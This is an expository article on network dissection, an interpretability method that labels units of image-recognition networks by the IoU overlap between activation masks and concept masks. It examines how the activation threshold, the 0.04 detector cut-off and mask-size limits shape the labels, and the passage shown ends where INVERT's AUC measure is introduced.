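# Limitations and practical difficulties of network dissection

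## How network dissection labels a unit

Network dissection is a method for finding out what the individual units of an image-recognition network respond to. A researcher runs a trained network on a large set of images in which people have outlined lamps, lawns, patches of sky and other things. For each unit, the researcher measures how much the areas where it is active overlap with the outlined areas. If the overlap with the outlined lamps is high enough, the researcher labels the unit "lamp" and records a score for how good the match is.

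Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017). They started from the observation that networks trained for one task sometimes contained parts that detected something else. A network trained only to name kinds of places contained a part that became active on table lamps, and an object classifier contained one that detected bicycle wheels. Such findings suggested that a network might partly sort its information into pieces that people have words for. The technical term is a disentangled representation, an encoding in which each internal variable corresponds to one meaningful factor of the scene.

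The paper addresses three questions. The first is what a disentangled representation is and how to detect and measure one. The second is whether the readable parts reflect something special about how the network arranges its information, or whether any random mixture of parts would look just as readable. The authors tested this by rotating a layer's representation. The third is which training conditions make networks more or less readable. Network dissection answers the first question and provides the measurements for the other two. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer successor by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), keeps the procedure unchanged and adds networks, experiments and a short discussion of where the method can go wrong.

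### Units and activation maps

The dissected networks are convolutional networks, which process an image through a stack of layers. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a convolutional layer as a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. A filter multiplies the values in one small region of the image by its weights and adds up the products. The layer usually replaces a negative sum with zero. Repeating this calculation across the whole image produces a grid of numbers, high where the image resembles the filter's pattern and low or zero elsewhere. The next layer's filters take these grids as input instead of the image, so later layers can respond to more complicated patterns.

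From here on, a unit is one such filter with its output, or one channel of a convolutional layer. Its activation map is the grid of numbers it outputs for one image. Some papers call a unit a "neuron" or "filter". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any single number that a network computes from its input, including weighted mixtures of channels. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that appears in much of this literature, has 256 units, and the last convolutional layer of the deeper VGG-16 has 512.

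An activation map preserves position, so a high number in its top left corner means that something in the top left of the picture strongly activated the unit. The map is much coarser than the picture. In AlexNet's fifth layer, it is a 13 by 13 grid of numbers for a picture more than 200 pixels wide. Each number depends on a sizeable patch of the picture, called the unit's receptive field at that location.

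### A word and a score instead of a picture

Most methods that predate network dissection show what a unit responds to by producing pictures. The simplest is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If they all contain dogs, the viewer concludes that the unit has something to do with dogs. This depends on human inspection, which Zhou and colleagues point out does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, whose layers can have thousands of units.

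Another approach, called activation maximisation, is to synthesise an image that strongly activates the unit. In the procedure Qin and colleagues describe, one starts from random pixels, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The images for deep layers tend to be unrealistic and hard to interpret, so researchers add constraints to make them look more natural. *DNNBrain*, a software toolbox for comparing networks with brains, offers both techniques along with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contribute most to an activation. Its demonstration used the AlexNet output units for ostrich, peacock and flamingo because each has a known category to check the images against, which units in the middle of a network lack.

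Dissection also shows the unit's top images, with the region where the unit fires highlighted in each. It then gives the unit a word from a fixed list and a score between 0 and 1. Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for *Network Dissection* displays thirty units from three networks, chosen as good examples, under the words "house", "dog", "train", "plant" and "airplane". Their scores range from 0.058 to 0.293, so even a good detector can score far below 1.

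Words and scores can be counted and compared across layers and networks, which the analysis in the 2017 paper required. However, each word has to come from the list. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in AlexNet's fourth layer that human raters described as a "windows" detector and the algorithm labelled "chequered". For another unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk". Neither description is absurd in either case, and a picture would have left the choice between them open.

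### The procedure step by step

The labelled pictures come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), a dataset merged from several existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, each image has a concept mask that marks the pixels carrying the label, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

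Network dissection first runs every Broden image $x$ through the network and records the activation map $A_k(x)$ of every unit $k$. It does no further training and computes no gradients, so it works on any trained convolutional network.

Next comes the decision about what counts as firing. Activations are continuous and different units run on different scales, so the method gives each unit its own cut value $T_k$. Pool all the numbers that unit $k$ outputs, over all images and all locations, and pick $T_k$ so that only the top 0.5 per cent lie above it:

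$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Here $a_k$ is a single activation of unit $k$, drawn from that pool, and the share 0.005 is the activation threshold, $\tau$. The cut is relative to the unit's own activations, so a unit with no describable meaning has a top 0.5 per cent just as a perfect lamp detector does, and both go through the same later steps. Looser values of $\tau$ make colour and texture words more likely.

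The activation map is far smaller than the concept masks, so the method enlarges it to their size by bilinear interpolation. It places each original value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest original values. It then applies the cut value $T_k$ to the enlarged map $S_k(x)$ and keeps the pixels where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$ as the activation mask $M_k(x)$.

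The order matters a little. Enlarging the activation map before thresholding it gives the mask smooth outlines, while thresholding first would leave a handful of square blocks to enlarge. Qin and colleagues' formula reverses the original order. The enlargement routine also affects the results. CSAILVision warns that results from *NetDissect Lite*, a lighter version of the software, differ slightly from the original's because it uses a faster routine.

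The method then compares the activation mask with the concept mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, IoU for short:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both masks, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. Both counts are summed over all images before the division, so the whole dataset gets one score, and an image with a large lamp affects that score more than an image with a small one. Oikarinen and colleagues write the same quantity as the probability that a pixel is both active and labelled, divided by the probability that it is active or labelled. This quantity is also called the Jaccard index. It equals 1 if the unit is active on exactly the labelled pixels, and 0 if the two masks never overlap.

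For each concept, the sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category, such as object-labelled images for "lamp" and texture-labelled images for "dotted". Broden's source collections carry different kinds of label, so a photograph from the texture collection may have no object labels even if it plainly shows a lamp. Including that photograph in the sums for "lamp" would count a lamp unit's correct response as an error.

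Each unit now has 1,197 scores. If the highest exceeds the cut-off of 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the corresponding concept. A unit may pass the cut-off for several concepts, but only the highest-scoring one becomes its label. Units whose best score is 0.04 or less get no label.

Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one of its units matches. This is usually smaller than the number of labelled units, since several units can share a label. A results page from their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, covers a fifth convolutional layer with 256 units. Of these, 99 reach the cut-off and together cover 61 concepts, while the other 157 have no label. Six units share the label "tree", with scores between 0.04 and 0.06, and five share "grass", with scores from 0.06 to 0.13.

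### A worked example

In this invented example, the dataset has 100 images of 100 by 100 pixels. Eighty have object labels, the other 20 have texture labels, and all 100 have colour labels. The unit being studied outputs a 10 by 10 activation map for each image.

Over the whole dataset the unit outputs 10,000 numbers, so the top 0.5 per cent is 50 numbers, and $T_k$ lies just below the smallest of these. Enlargement turns each original location into a region of about 100 pixels. If every number simply became a square block, the activation masks would contain 5,000 pixels in all. Interpolation smooths the peaks, however, and let us say that 4,000 pixels still exceed $T_k$, of which 3,800 lie in the object-labelled images and 200 in the texture-labelled ones. (A short workshop paper on the method, *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, describes $T_k$ as selecting 0.5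 per cent of the pixels. That holds only approximately if one computes the cut on the small map and applies it to the large one.)

Of the three concepts on the list, "lamp" covers 12,000 pixels, "yellow" covers 70,000, and "dotted" covers 100,000 because it labels ten whole texture images.

| Concept | Images counted | Firing pixels in them | Labelled pixels | In both masks | In either mask | IoU |
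|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (object) | 80 | 3,800 | 12,000 | 2,400 | 13,400 | 0.179 |
| yellow (colour) | 100 | 4,000 | 70,000 | 3,200 | 70,800 | 0.045 |
| dotted (texture) | 20 | 200 | 100,000 | 150 | 100,050 | 0.001 |

The number of pixels in either mask is the firing pixels plus the labelled pixels, minus those counted twice. For "lamp" that is 3,800 + 12,000 − 2,400 = 13,400, and 2,400 divided by 13,400 gives 0.179.

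The unit is labelled "lamp". Of the pixels where it fires, 80 per cent are yellow, while only 63 per cent of those in the object-labelled images lie on a lamp. "Yellow" still scores far lower than "lamp" because the unit does not fire on most of the yellow in the dataset. Its score of 0.045 is above the cut-off of 0.04, however, so if nobody had outlined the lamps, the same unit would have been recorded as a colour detector.

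### Whether people agree with the words

The procedure does not check whether a person would choose the winning word. Bau and colleagues checked this separately with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs in 205 categories. Earlier work had collected human-written descriptions of the network's units. The team kept only the units whose descriptions a group of raters confirmed, which left 194 of 256 in the fifth layer. Raters then saw a phrase and fifteen images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from network dissection.

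In the fifth layer, raters accepted 91 per cent of the human phrases and 71 per cent of the dissection labels. In the first layer, they accepted 82 and 37 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak first-layer result to Broden's low-level colour and texture concepts, which described only a minority of those units well. Even in the fifth layer, raters rejected more than a quarter of the labels, although the test included only units that people had found describable. The test also used only the fifteen images with the strongest activations, so a label can fit those images and still describe poorly what the unit does on the rest of the dataset.

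### Choices the user makes

Whoever runs the method chooses the activation threshold $\tau$, the detector cut-off and the probing dataset, which consists of labelled images and a list of concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the original team, raised $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.01 and replaced the hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that predicts which pixels belong to which concept. Its list has 1,825 concepts. The cut-off stayed at 4 per cent, but because of the other changes, detector counts from the 2017 and 2020 versions don't measure quite the same thing.

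The user also picks the layer. In the VGG-16 network of the 2020 paper, units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 parts, while units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes and 25 parts. Any count of a network's object detectors therefore needs to specify the layer.

The remaining choice is what to label. The original method labels single units, but the same scoring works on anything that yields an activation map. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to learned directions, each a weighted combination of a layer's units. For one ResNet18 network, it reports 407 detectors that cover 269 concepts, again with a cut-off of 0.04.

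### The biases that the authors listed

In the discussion at the end of their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues name five ways in which the results may mislead:

1. A unit that detects something absent from Broden goes unidentified; their example is "the corner of a room", which is also hard to name.
2. A unit may detect something narrower than any Broden concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and then score too low on "chair" to count as a detector.
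3. The method scores units one at a time, so it misses a group of units that represent a concept jointly.
4. A unit may not be centred in its receptive field, in which case the enlarged activation map can be off by a few pixels.
5. The number of unique detectors may favour large networks.

The list includes no estimates of size, but the paper's comparison of architectures gives some idea of how large the fifth item is. ResNet has the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG has the most relative to the number of units in the layer. Zhou and colleagues still used the plain count to measure a network's interpretability because, they argued, it better reflects the diversity of concepts.

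## The activation threshold

The list of biases leaves out the activation threshold τ, which Zhou and colleagues discuss separately. The threshold determines which pixels count as firing, so it affects every score a unit receives.

### τ and the detector cut-off

Network dissection has two thresholds that are easy to mix up. The activation threshold τ is a share of a unit's own activations, 0.005 in the original method. The detector cut-off of 0.04 is an IoU value, and it applies only after the method has found the unit's best concept.

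Changing the activation threshold τ can change a unit's label, because it alters the activation masks and therefore the unit's IoU scores for all concepts. Raising the detector cut-off can only remove a label, because the concept with the highest IoU stays the same.

Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Zhou and colleagues use τ for the share. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) uses it for the activation values at the two ends of a range. The paper also calls the usual setting, the top 0.5 per cent, the "0.005 percentile", which would literally mean 0.005 per cent.

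### What happens when τ changes

Zhou and colleagues relabelled the units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 scene photographs, using values of τ from 0.0025 to 0.04. The method identified fewer objects when τ was below 0.005, and it gave more units labels for generic concepts such as colours and textures when τ was above that value.

They also followed two units, plotting IoU against τ for every Broden concept that scores highest at some setting. At τ = 0.005, one unit matches paintings and the other matches horses. At looser settings, both match the colour brown. Both sets of labels are correct, since the two units respond to brown things in general, but one responds most strongly to paintings and the other to horses. A user who saw only the labels from the looser settings would think the two units detected the same thing.

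The threshold τ was set at 0.005 to bring out fine-grained concepts. That is a sensible reason, but it rests on what the researchers hoped to find and does not show that activations in the top 0.5 per cent differ in kind from those just below. Someone who suspected that a network relied on colour would have reason to use a looser threshold. The number of object detectors found in a layer also partly reflects a threshold chosen because it brings out objects. This affects comparisons between networks at the same τ less than statements about how many object detectors a single network has.

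The same paper uses a much looser threshold to explain a classifier's individual predictions. Zhou and colleagues highlight the region of the image where an important unit fires, keeping the top 20% of the unit's activations in that image. That is 40 times the share used for labelling, so the highlighted region can include pixels that would not have counted as firing when the unit was labelled.

### How mask size limits the score

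Part of the sweep's result would follow from arithmetic whatever the units detected. Let $m$ be the share of pixels in the activation mask, $p$ the share in the concept mask, and $i$ the share in both. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{i}{m + p - i}$$

The overlap $i$ cannot be larger than the smaller mask, and the area covered by at least one mask cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} \leq \frac{\min(m, p)}{\max(m, p)}$$

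A unit reaches this limit only if one mask lies entirely inside the other.

At the original setting, $m$ is about 0.005. A concept larger than the activation mask can pass the IoU cut-off of 0.04 only if it covers less than 12.5 per cent of the pixels ($0.005/p > 0.04$). A concept smaller than the mask must cover more than 0.02 per cent ($p/0.005 > 0.04$). No unit can count as a detector for a concept outside these bounds, however well it tracks the concept. For example, if sky covers 13 per cent of a dataset and a unit fires only on sky, its mask covers about a twenty-sixth of the sky, so its IoU is 0.038 and it gets no label.

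These bounds are calculated, not measured, and they assume that $m$ equals τ. In practice $m$ varies, partly because enlarging the activation map changes the share of pixels above the cut value and because each score counts only images with labels of the same category. The invented lamp unit from the worked example fired on 0.4 per cent of all pixels but on only 0.1 per cent of those in the texture-labelled images. "Dotted" covered half of the pixels in those images, so the unit's IoU with "dotted" could not have exceeded 0.002.

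In the same example, the limit affects which word is chosen. "Yellow" scored 0.045 out of a possible 0.057, or 79 per cent of its maximum, while "lamp" scored 0.179 out of a possible 0.317, or 57 per cent. "Lamp" was chosen even though it reached a smaller share of its maximum, because it is a smaller concept and so has a much higher limit.

Colours are the clearest case in Broden. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1 per cent of the pixels. The table gives the bounds for several values of τ, again assuming that $m$ equals τ, along with the highest possible IoU for an average colour and for an object that covers 0.2 per cent of the pixels.

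| τ | Smallest concept that can pass 0.04 | Largest concept that can pass 0.04 | Highest IoU, average colour | Highest IoU, small object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.01% | 6.25% | 0.028 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.02% | 12.5% | 0.055 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 25% | 0.110 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.16% | 100% | 0.440 | 0.05 |

When τ is 0.0025, a colour of average frequency cannot become a label. At 0.005 it can, but only if about 74 per cent of the unit's firing pixels have that colour. At 0.04 the requirement is under 13 per cent, and a unit that fired on random pixels would reach 9 per cent. Between 0.005 and 0.04, the small object's highest possible score falls from 0.40 to 0.05. This arithmetic alone would turn many object labels into colour labels as τ rises. It is also consistent with the loss of object labels below 0.005, because a concept larger than the activation mask scores lower as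 the mask shrinks.

A change of label along the sweep is weak evidence about the unit until someone accounts for size. None of this shows whether the painting unit detects brown or paintings.

### Dividing activations into ranges

La Rosa and colleagues object to using a single range of activations. The usual threshold excludes 99.5 per cent of a unit's activations, and they argue that a layer could look uninterpretable at its highest activations but be interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse.

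Clustered Compositional Explanations collects all of a unit's non-zero activations over the dataset and divides them into five ranges with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby values. For each range, the activation mask consists of the pixels whose activation falls within that range, and the method searches for the label with the highest IoU. The labels are compositional explanations, made of up to three concepts joined by AND, OR and AND NOT. A faster search makes it practical to find five of them per unit.

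Most of the experiments use the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, with labelled images from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden. Others use a layer of DenseNet161 that has no ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero.

| Range | Average IoU, ResNet18 | Unspecialized, ResNet18 | Unspecialized, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
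| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

La Rosa and colleagues call a range "unspecialized" when its label gives no specific information about the unit. In the lowest range of ResNet18, they found the same few labels for many units, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or two colours with "sky". To find out what these labels meant, they ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and every range received labels of this kind. They call these default labels, which the algorithm returns when it has nothing better to match. Among 128 sampled ResNet18 units, 93 per cent had a default label in the lowest range.

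A filter with random weights still responds to brightness and colour, so an untrained network is not purely a source of noise, and a default label may reflect some real sensitivity to colour. The comparison shows only that training has added nothing the method can detect in that range.

In DenseNet161, the default labels gather in the middle because the network's activations can be negative, and those close to zero fall into the third range. Default labels therefore go with activations near zero, whatever their rank. In rare cases, a range has a mixed label that starts with default concepts and ends with a specific one. The authors suspect that this happens when the clustering algorithm puts a boundary in the wrong place.

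IoU is highest in the least informative ranges. In ResNet18 it falls from 0.27 in the lowest range to 0.09 in the highest, and in DenseNet161 it peaks at 0.26 in the second and third ranges, where default labels are most common. The size limit helps to explain this. Three colours of average frequency joined by OR cover 27 per cent of the pixels, and an activation mask must cover at least 7 per cent of the pixels to reach an IoU of 0.27 with such a label. Two areas that large will overlap a good deal by chance.

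Comparing the method's average IoU over all five ranges, 0.15, with the 0.05 of ordinary network dissection therefore overstates its advantage. La Rosa and colleagues note that the two lowest ranges pull the average up. A fairer comparison uses only the highest range, which contains the usual top 0.5 per cent and extends somewhat below it. Labels for this range have an average IoU of 0.09 and cover 22 per cent of the firing pixels, compared with 0.08 and 15 per cent for compositional labels at the usual threshold. These figures do not suggest that labels get worse just below the top 0.5 per cent.

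La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the network uses the lower activations by masking one range at a time and counting how often its prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7 per cent of predictions, and masking each of the others changed between 11.6 and 13.8 per cent. Masking the top 0.5 per cent alone changed 12.9 per cent. The lower activations, including those with default labels, therefore affect the output. But the top 0.5 per cent has as much effect as ranges that include far more of the image, so it is a reasonable choice if one can examine only one range.

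### Does size explain the change of labels?

La Rosa and colleagues concluded that mask size alone does not explain why labels change with the threshold. They based this on tests of 100 ResNet18 units, starting with the top 0.5 per cent of activations and widening the range in steps to the top half. They then did the same from the other end, starting with the lowest non-zero activations. As the top range widened, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common.

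Their first argument, about small concepts, fails because it misjudges how IoU behaves as the activation mask grows. They grant that a larger mask overlaps more with large concepts, but argue that it also overlaps more with small ones, and that the mix of labels should stay about the same because the IoU of small concepts approaches 1 faster. The share of the concept that the mask covers does approach 1, but IoU also counts the firing pixels outside the concept, and these keep increasing after the mask has covered the concept completely. For an object that covers 0.2 per cent of the pixels, a mask that covers half the dataset cannot score above 0.004.

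The second argument is that colours and objects have similar average areas, yet colours gain from a wider range and objects lose. If "average area" means a concept's area in the images that contain it, this comparison leaves out how many images those are. IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, and Zhou and colleagues count 59,250 images for the average Broden colour and 491 for the average object. With equal areas per image, the colour would cover about 120 times as many pixels. The ratio will be different in the ADE20K images alone, but every pixel there also has a colour name.

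The third argument is stronger. Ranges of equal size at the top and bottom of a unit's activations receive different kinds of label. If the masks are the same size, each concept has the same highest possible IoU with both, so the size limit cannot cause the difference. Results from untrained networks also suggest this, because even their highest ranges got default labels, while none of the sampled units in the trained ResNet18 had one in its highest range. However, k-means sets the ranges separately for each unit, so masks from the trained and untrained networks may differ in size.

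Size therefore accounts for much of the shift from objects to colours as the threshold loosens, but for little of the contrast between strong and weak activations. Separating the effects of size and activation strength more fully would require comparing slices of equal size across the full range of a unit's activations, and the published comparison covers only the two ends.

The same problem affects what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization. In layers with ReLU, they find that lower activation ranges match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more specific objects. Unit 455 in ResNet18, for example, matches streets in increasingly specific contexts from range to range. Unit 368 is polysemantic, since it matches a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. The pattern of specialization also appears in the images, where high activations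 lie on an object and lower ones on its surroundings.

Some of this would happen anyway. If the lower ranges take in more pixels, the size limit favours larger concepts there, and large concepts tend to be general. Interpolation can also explain the surroundings. It places intermediate values around each high one, so even a unit that responded only to the object would appear to have a ring of weaker activation around it. Unit 455 is more persuasive evidence than the general trend, because its labels stay on one subject while becoming narrower.

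### What the clustering leaves arbitrary

Splitting the activations into ranges removes the need to choose τ, but the user then has to choose how many ranges to use and how to set their boundaries.

La Rosa and colleagues use clustering because they want each range to hold activations with a shared meaning, such as all the activations that respond to cars. A split at fixed percentages might put half the car pixels in one range and half in the next, and then neither range would match "car" very well. But K-means groups activations only by their numerical values, without using the images or labels, so it can also split the car pixels. The authors list this dependence on the clustering algorithm among the method's limitations.

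They settled on five ranges after also trying ten and fifteen. With more ranges, fewer than about 30 per cent of the labels were new. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), reports that average IoU fell from 0.15 with five ranges to 0.09 with ten and 0.07 with fifteen, and that when there were many ranges, 75 per cent of labels were repeated in neighbouring ones. Part of the fall in IoU may again be due to size, because a narrower range of activations covers less of any large concept. The thesis explains that K-means was chosen because it was the only publicly available algorithm that could handle the amount of data, since the others needed too much time or memory for an ordinary workstation. Another algorithm might produce different ranges and therefore different labels, and the thesis suggests that one designed for this task could make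 more ranges worthwhile.

### Later rules for selecting activations

The original threshold remains in common use. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe current practice as a choice between the top 0.005 and clustering, and they use the top 0.005 in their own main experiments. Their paper concerns the search for the best label, but it rewrites IoU in a form that makes the role of τ easy to see:

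$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both masks}}{\text{firing pixels} + \text{labelled pixels where the unit does not fire}}$$

Once the user sets τ, the number of pixels where a unit fires is the same for every label. A label can score higher only by overlapping more with those pixels or by covering less of the area where the unit does not fire. At τ = 0.005, an average colour covers an area outside the activation mask that is at least 17 times the size of the mask. La Rosa and Gilpin also report that their search slows down considerably on unspecialized ranges and on units with an IoU below 0.04, because so many combinations of concepts score about the same.

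*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the clustered activation ranges but changes the source of the concept masks. In this experiment, the range affected average IoU far more than the source of the masks did. With masks drawn by people, average IoU is 0.192 in the first range and 0.097 in the third. Using model-generated masks instead changes each figure by less than 0.01.

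Other methods select whole images instead of pixels and define a strong response differently. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) measures each image against the unit's maximum activation. After comparing several cut-offs, including one at 50 per cent, the paper took images at 80 per cent or more of the maximum as positive examples and those at 20 per cent or less as negative. This leaves out images with intermediate activations, which are ambiguous. Because both cut-offs depend on the single strongest activation, one unusual image can change which others qualify.

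*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares a unit's highest activations with its median activation. If they are only slightly above the median, the method treats this as a sign that the unit has no clear preference, which τ cannot show. On a ResNet-50 network, one measure of label quality stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 as the required ratio varied from 4 to 12. This stability is encouraging for methods of this type but provides little evidence about network dissection, where a looser threshold enlarges the mask and so changes which concepts can score well.

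The threshold can also affect measures other than IoU. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) uses learned units with verbal descriptions to compare image generators. It found that higher thresholds made the units fire less often and lowered all of its measures, but made the differences between generators easier to see. Such scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same threshold.

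Someone who keeps using network dissection can repeat the test that Zhou and colleagues ran on the painting and horse units. With the activations stored, they can relabel units at several values of τ without running the network again. If a unit has the same label from 0.0025 to 0.04, the label does not depend on the threshold in that range. If the label changes to "brown" at 0.01, the user should report the threshold along with the label.

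## The overlap score and the cut-off for calling a unit a detector

After τ sets a unit's activation mask, the rest of the procedure depends on the IoU. The detector cut-off of 0.04 is low on a scale that runs to 1, and the concept with the highest overlap sometimes describes the unit poorly.

### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels over the whole dataset, and lamps also cover 1,000 pixels. If 77 pixels lie in both masks, 1,923 lie in at least one, and the overlap score is 77 divided by 1,923, or just over 0.04. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 923 of the pixels it fires on are not lamp pixels and it misses 923 lamp pixels.

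Quite different units can reach the same score. Let $P$ be the share of the unit's firing pixels that lie on the concept, and $R$ the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit fires. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1$$

and a unit passes the cut-off whenever $1/P + 1/R$ is less than 26.

| Firing pixels that lie on the concept ($P$) | Share of the concept that the unit must exceed ($R$) |
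|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 4% | cannot pass |

A unit in the top row fires only on lamps but misses most of them, while a unit in the 5 per cent row fires on something else 19 times out of 20. Both have an IoU of about 0.04, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. La Rosa and colleagues remove this ambiguity by reporting the share of firing pixels that a label covers alongside its IoU.

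For any one concept, 0.04 is still well above chance. A unit that fired on a random 0.5 per cent of pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025 with a concept that covers as many pixels, and about 0.005 with a colour of average frequency. But dissection keeps the best of 1,197 scores, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Firing pixels also come in patches, so a few images can produce most of the overlap with a rare concept, and some Broden concepts have only ten images. A unit's score should therefore be compared with the best score that a unit with no preference would get across all the concepts.

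### The defence of the cut-off and the objection to it

Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off in one sentence, saying that a different value changes how many units count as detectors in every network but doesn't change the order of the networks. Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim. Neither paper shows the counts at other cut-offs, although Zhou and colleagues do show them at other values of τ.

If the order of the networks does hold across cut-offs, the choice of cut-off doesn't affect comparisons between them, such as the finding that networks trained on scenes have more detectors than those trained on objects. But the order may not hold for networks that weren't tested. For example, a network with 60 concepts that score between 0.04 and 0.06 would rank above one with 40 concepts that all score above 0.1 if the cut-off were 0.04, but below it if the cut-off were 0.08.

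Even if the order is stable, statements about one unit or one layer still depend on the cut-off. In the layer on the MIT results page described earlier, a cut-off of 0.07 would remove all six "tree" detectors. The layer would count as 39 per cent interpretable only at a cut-off of 0.04.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical paper, Freiesleben (2023) finds the IoU cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and unexplained. Even the best example units, he writes, have an IoU of no more than about 0.3. Only a small fraction of the units in ResNet pass the cut-off for any concept, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. He concludes that the evidence for concepts in single units is very weak.

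He is right that the explanation is missing. A stable ranking would be an equally good reason to choose 0.03 or 0.06. The low cut-off also makes the small number of detectors more damaging, because most units score below even this cut-off.

But Freiesleben also treats IoU as a percentage of agreement, and once describes the cut-off as highlighting the same regions "in 4% of cases". A unit with an IoU of 0.04 may have all its firing pixels on the concept. A unit with an IoU of 0.3 may have 60 per cent of its firing pixels on the concept and cover 37.5 per cent of it. The size limit also keeps many scores far below 1 however good the match. No overlap score can test his other main requirement, that removing a unit should damage what the network does with the concept.

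Average scores lie close to the cut-off or below it. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) used the ADE20K images to dissect a ResNet18 trained on scenes. In the last of its four blocks of layers, the IoU of each unit's best concept averaged 0.058, with a standard deviation of 0.032. La Rosa and colleagues give a similar figure, 0.05, for the same kind of network.

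One block earlier, the mean was 0.012 and the standard deviation 0.001. With so little spread, none of that block's 256 units can have reached the standard cut-off of 0.04, so none would be reported as detectors. Most of them would pass a cut-off of 0.01.

### What the human raters accepted

Human judgement is a check that does not depend on a cut-off. The Mechanical Turk study described earlier covered all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Three people had written a phrase for each unit, and the researchers kept the most common one. If the three disagreed, the researchers kept the phrase whose writer was most confident in it.

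| Layer | Units with a confirmed human phrase | Human phrases accepted | Dissection labels accepted | Accepted labels as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It gives the share of a layer's units that had both a meaning people could name and a dissection label that raters accepted.

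The comparison favours the human phrases, because only they had been through an earlier round of confirmation. Even so, the raters rejected between 9 and 24 per cent of them, so a perfect labelling method would probably not have scored 100 per cent. The fifth layer's 71 per cent looks better against the human rate of 91 per cent than it does alone.

Zhou and colleagues also break the results down by type of label. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75 per cent of the object labels. For the 21 scene units, they accepted 86 per cent of the labels and 81 per cent of the human phrases, a difference of one unit. Texture labels did worst. For the 23 texture units, raters accepted 39 per cent of the labels and 96 per cent of the human phrases. Those units evidently had a meaning that people could recognise, but the best-scoring texture label usually didn't describe it.

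None of this shows whether 0.04 is the right cut-off. In every layer, the counts for the label types add up to the number of units tested, so the raters apparently judged each unit's best label even when it scored below the cut-off. But the published acceptance rates are broken down only by layer and label type. Justifying a cut-off would require the acceptance rate at each level of IoU, to show whether people reject labels that score 0.03 more often than labels that score 0.06.

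### When the highest overlap picks the wrong word

Bykov and colleagues argue that the score itself is at fault. Their method, INVERT, replaces IoU with a measure that works on whole images. It averages a unit's activation map into one number per image, written $\bar a_k(x)$. For a concept $c$, it then pairs every image $x^+$ that contains the concept with every image $x^-$ that does not, and counts how often the first has the higher average:

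$$\mathrm{AUC}_{k,c} = P\big(\bar a_k(x^+) > \bar a_k(x^-)\big)$$

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance. INVERT does not need an activation threshold or a concept mask.

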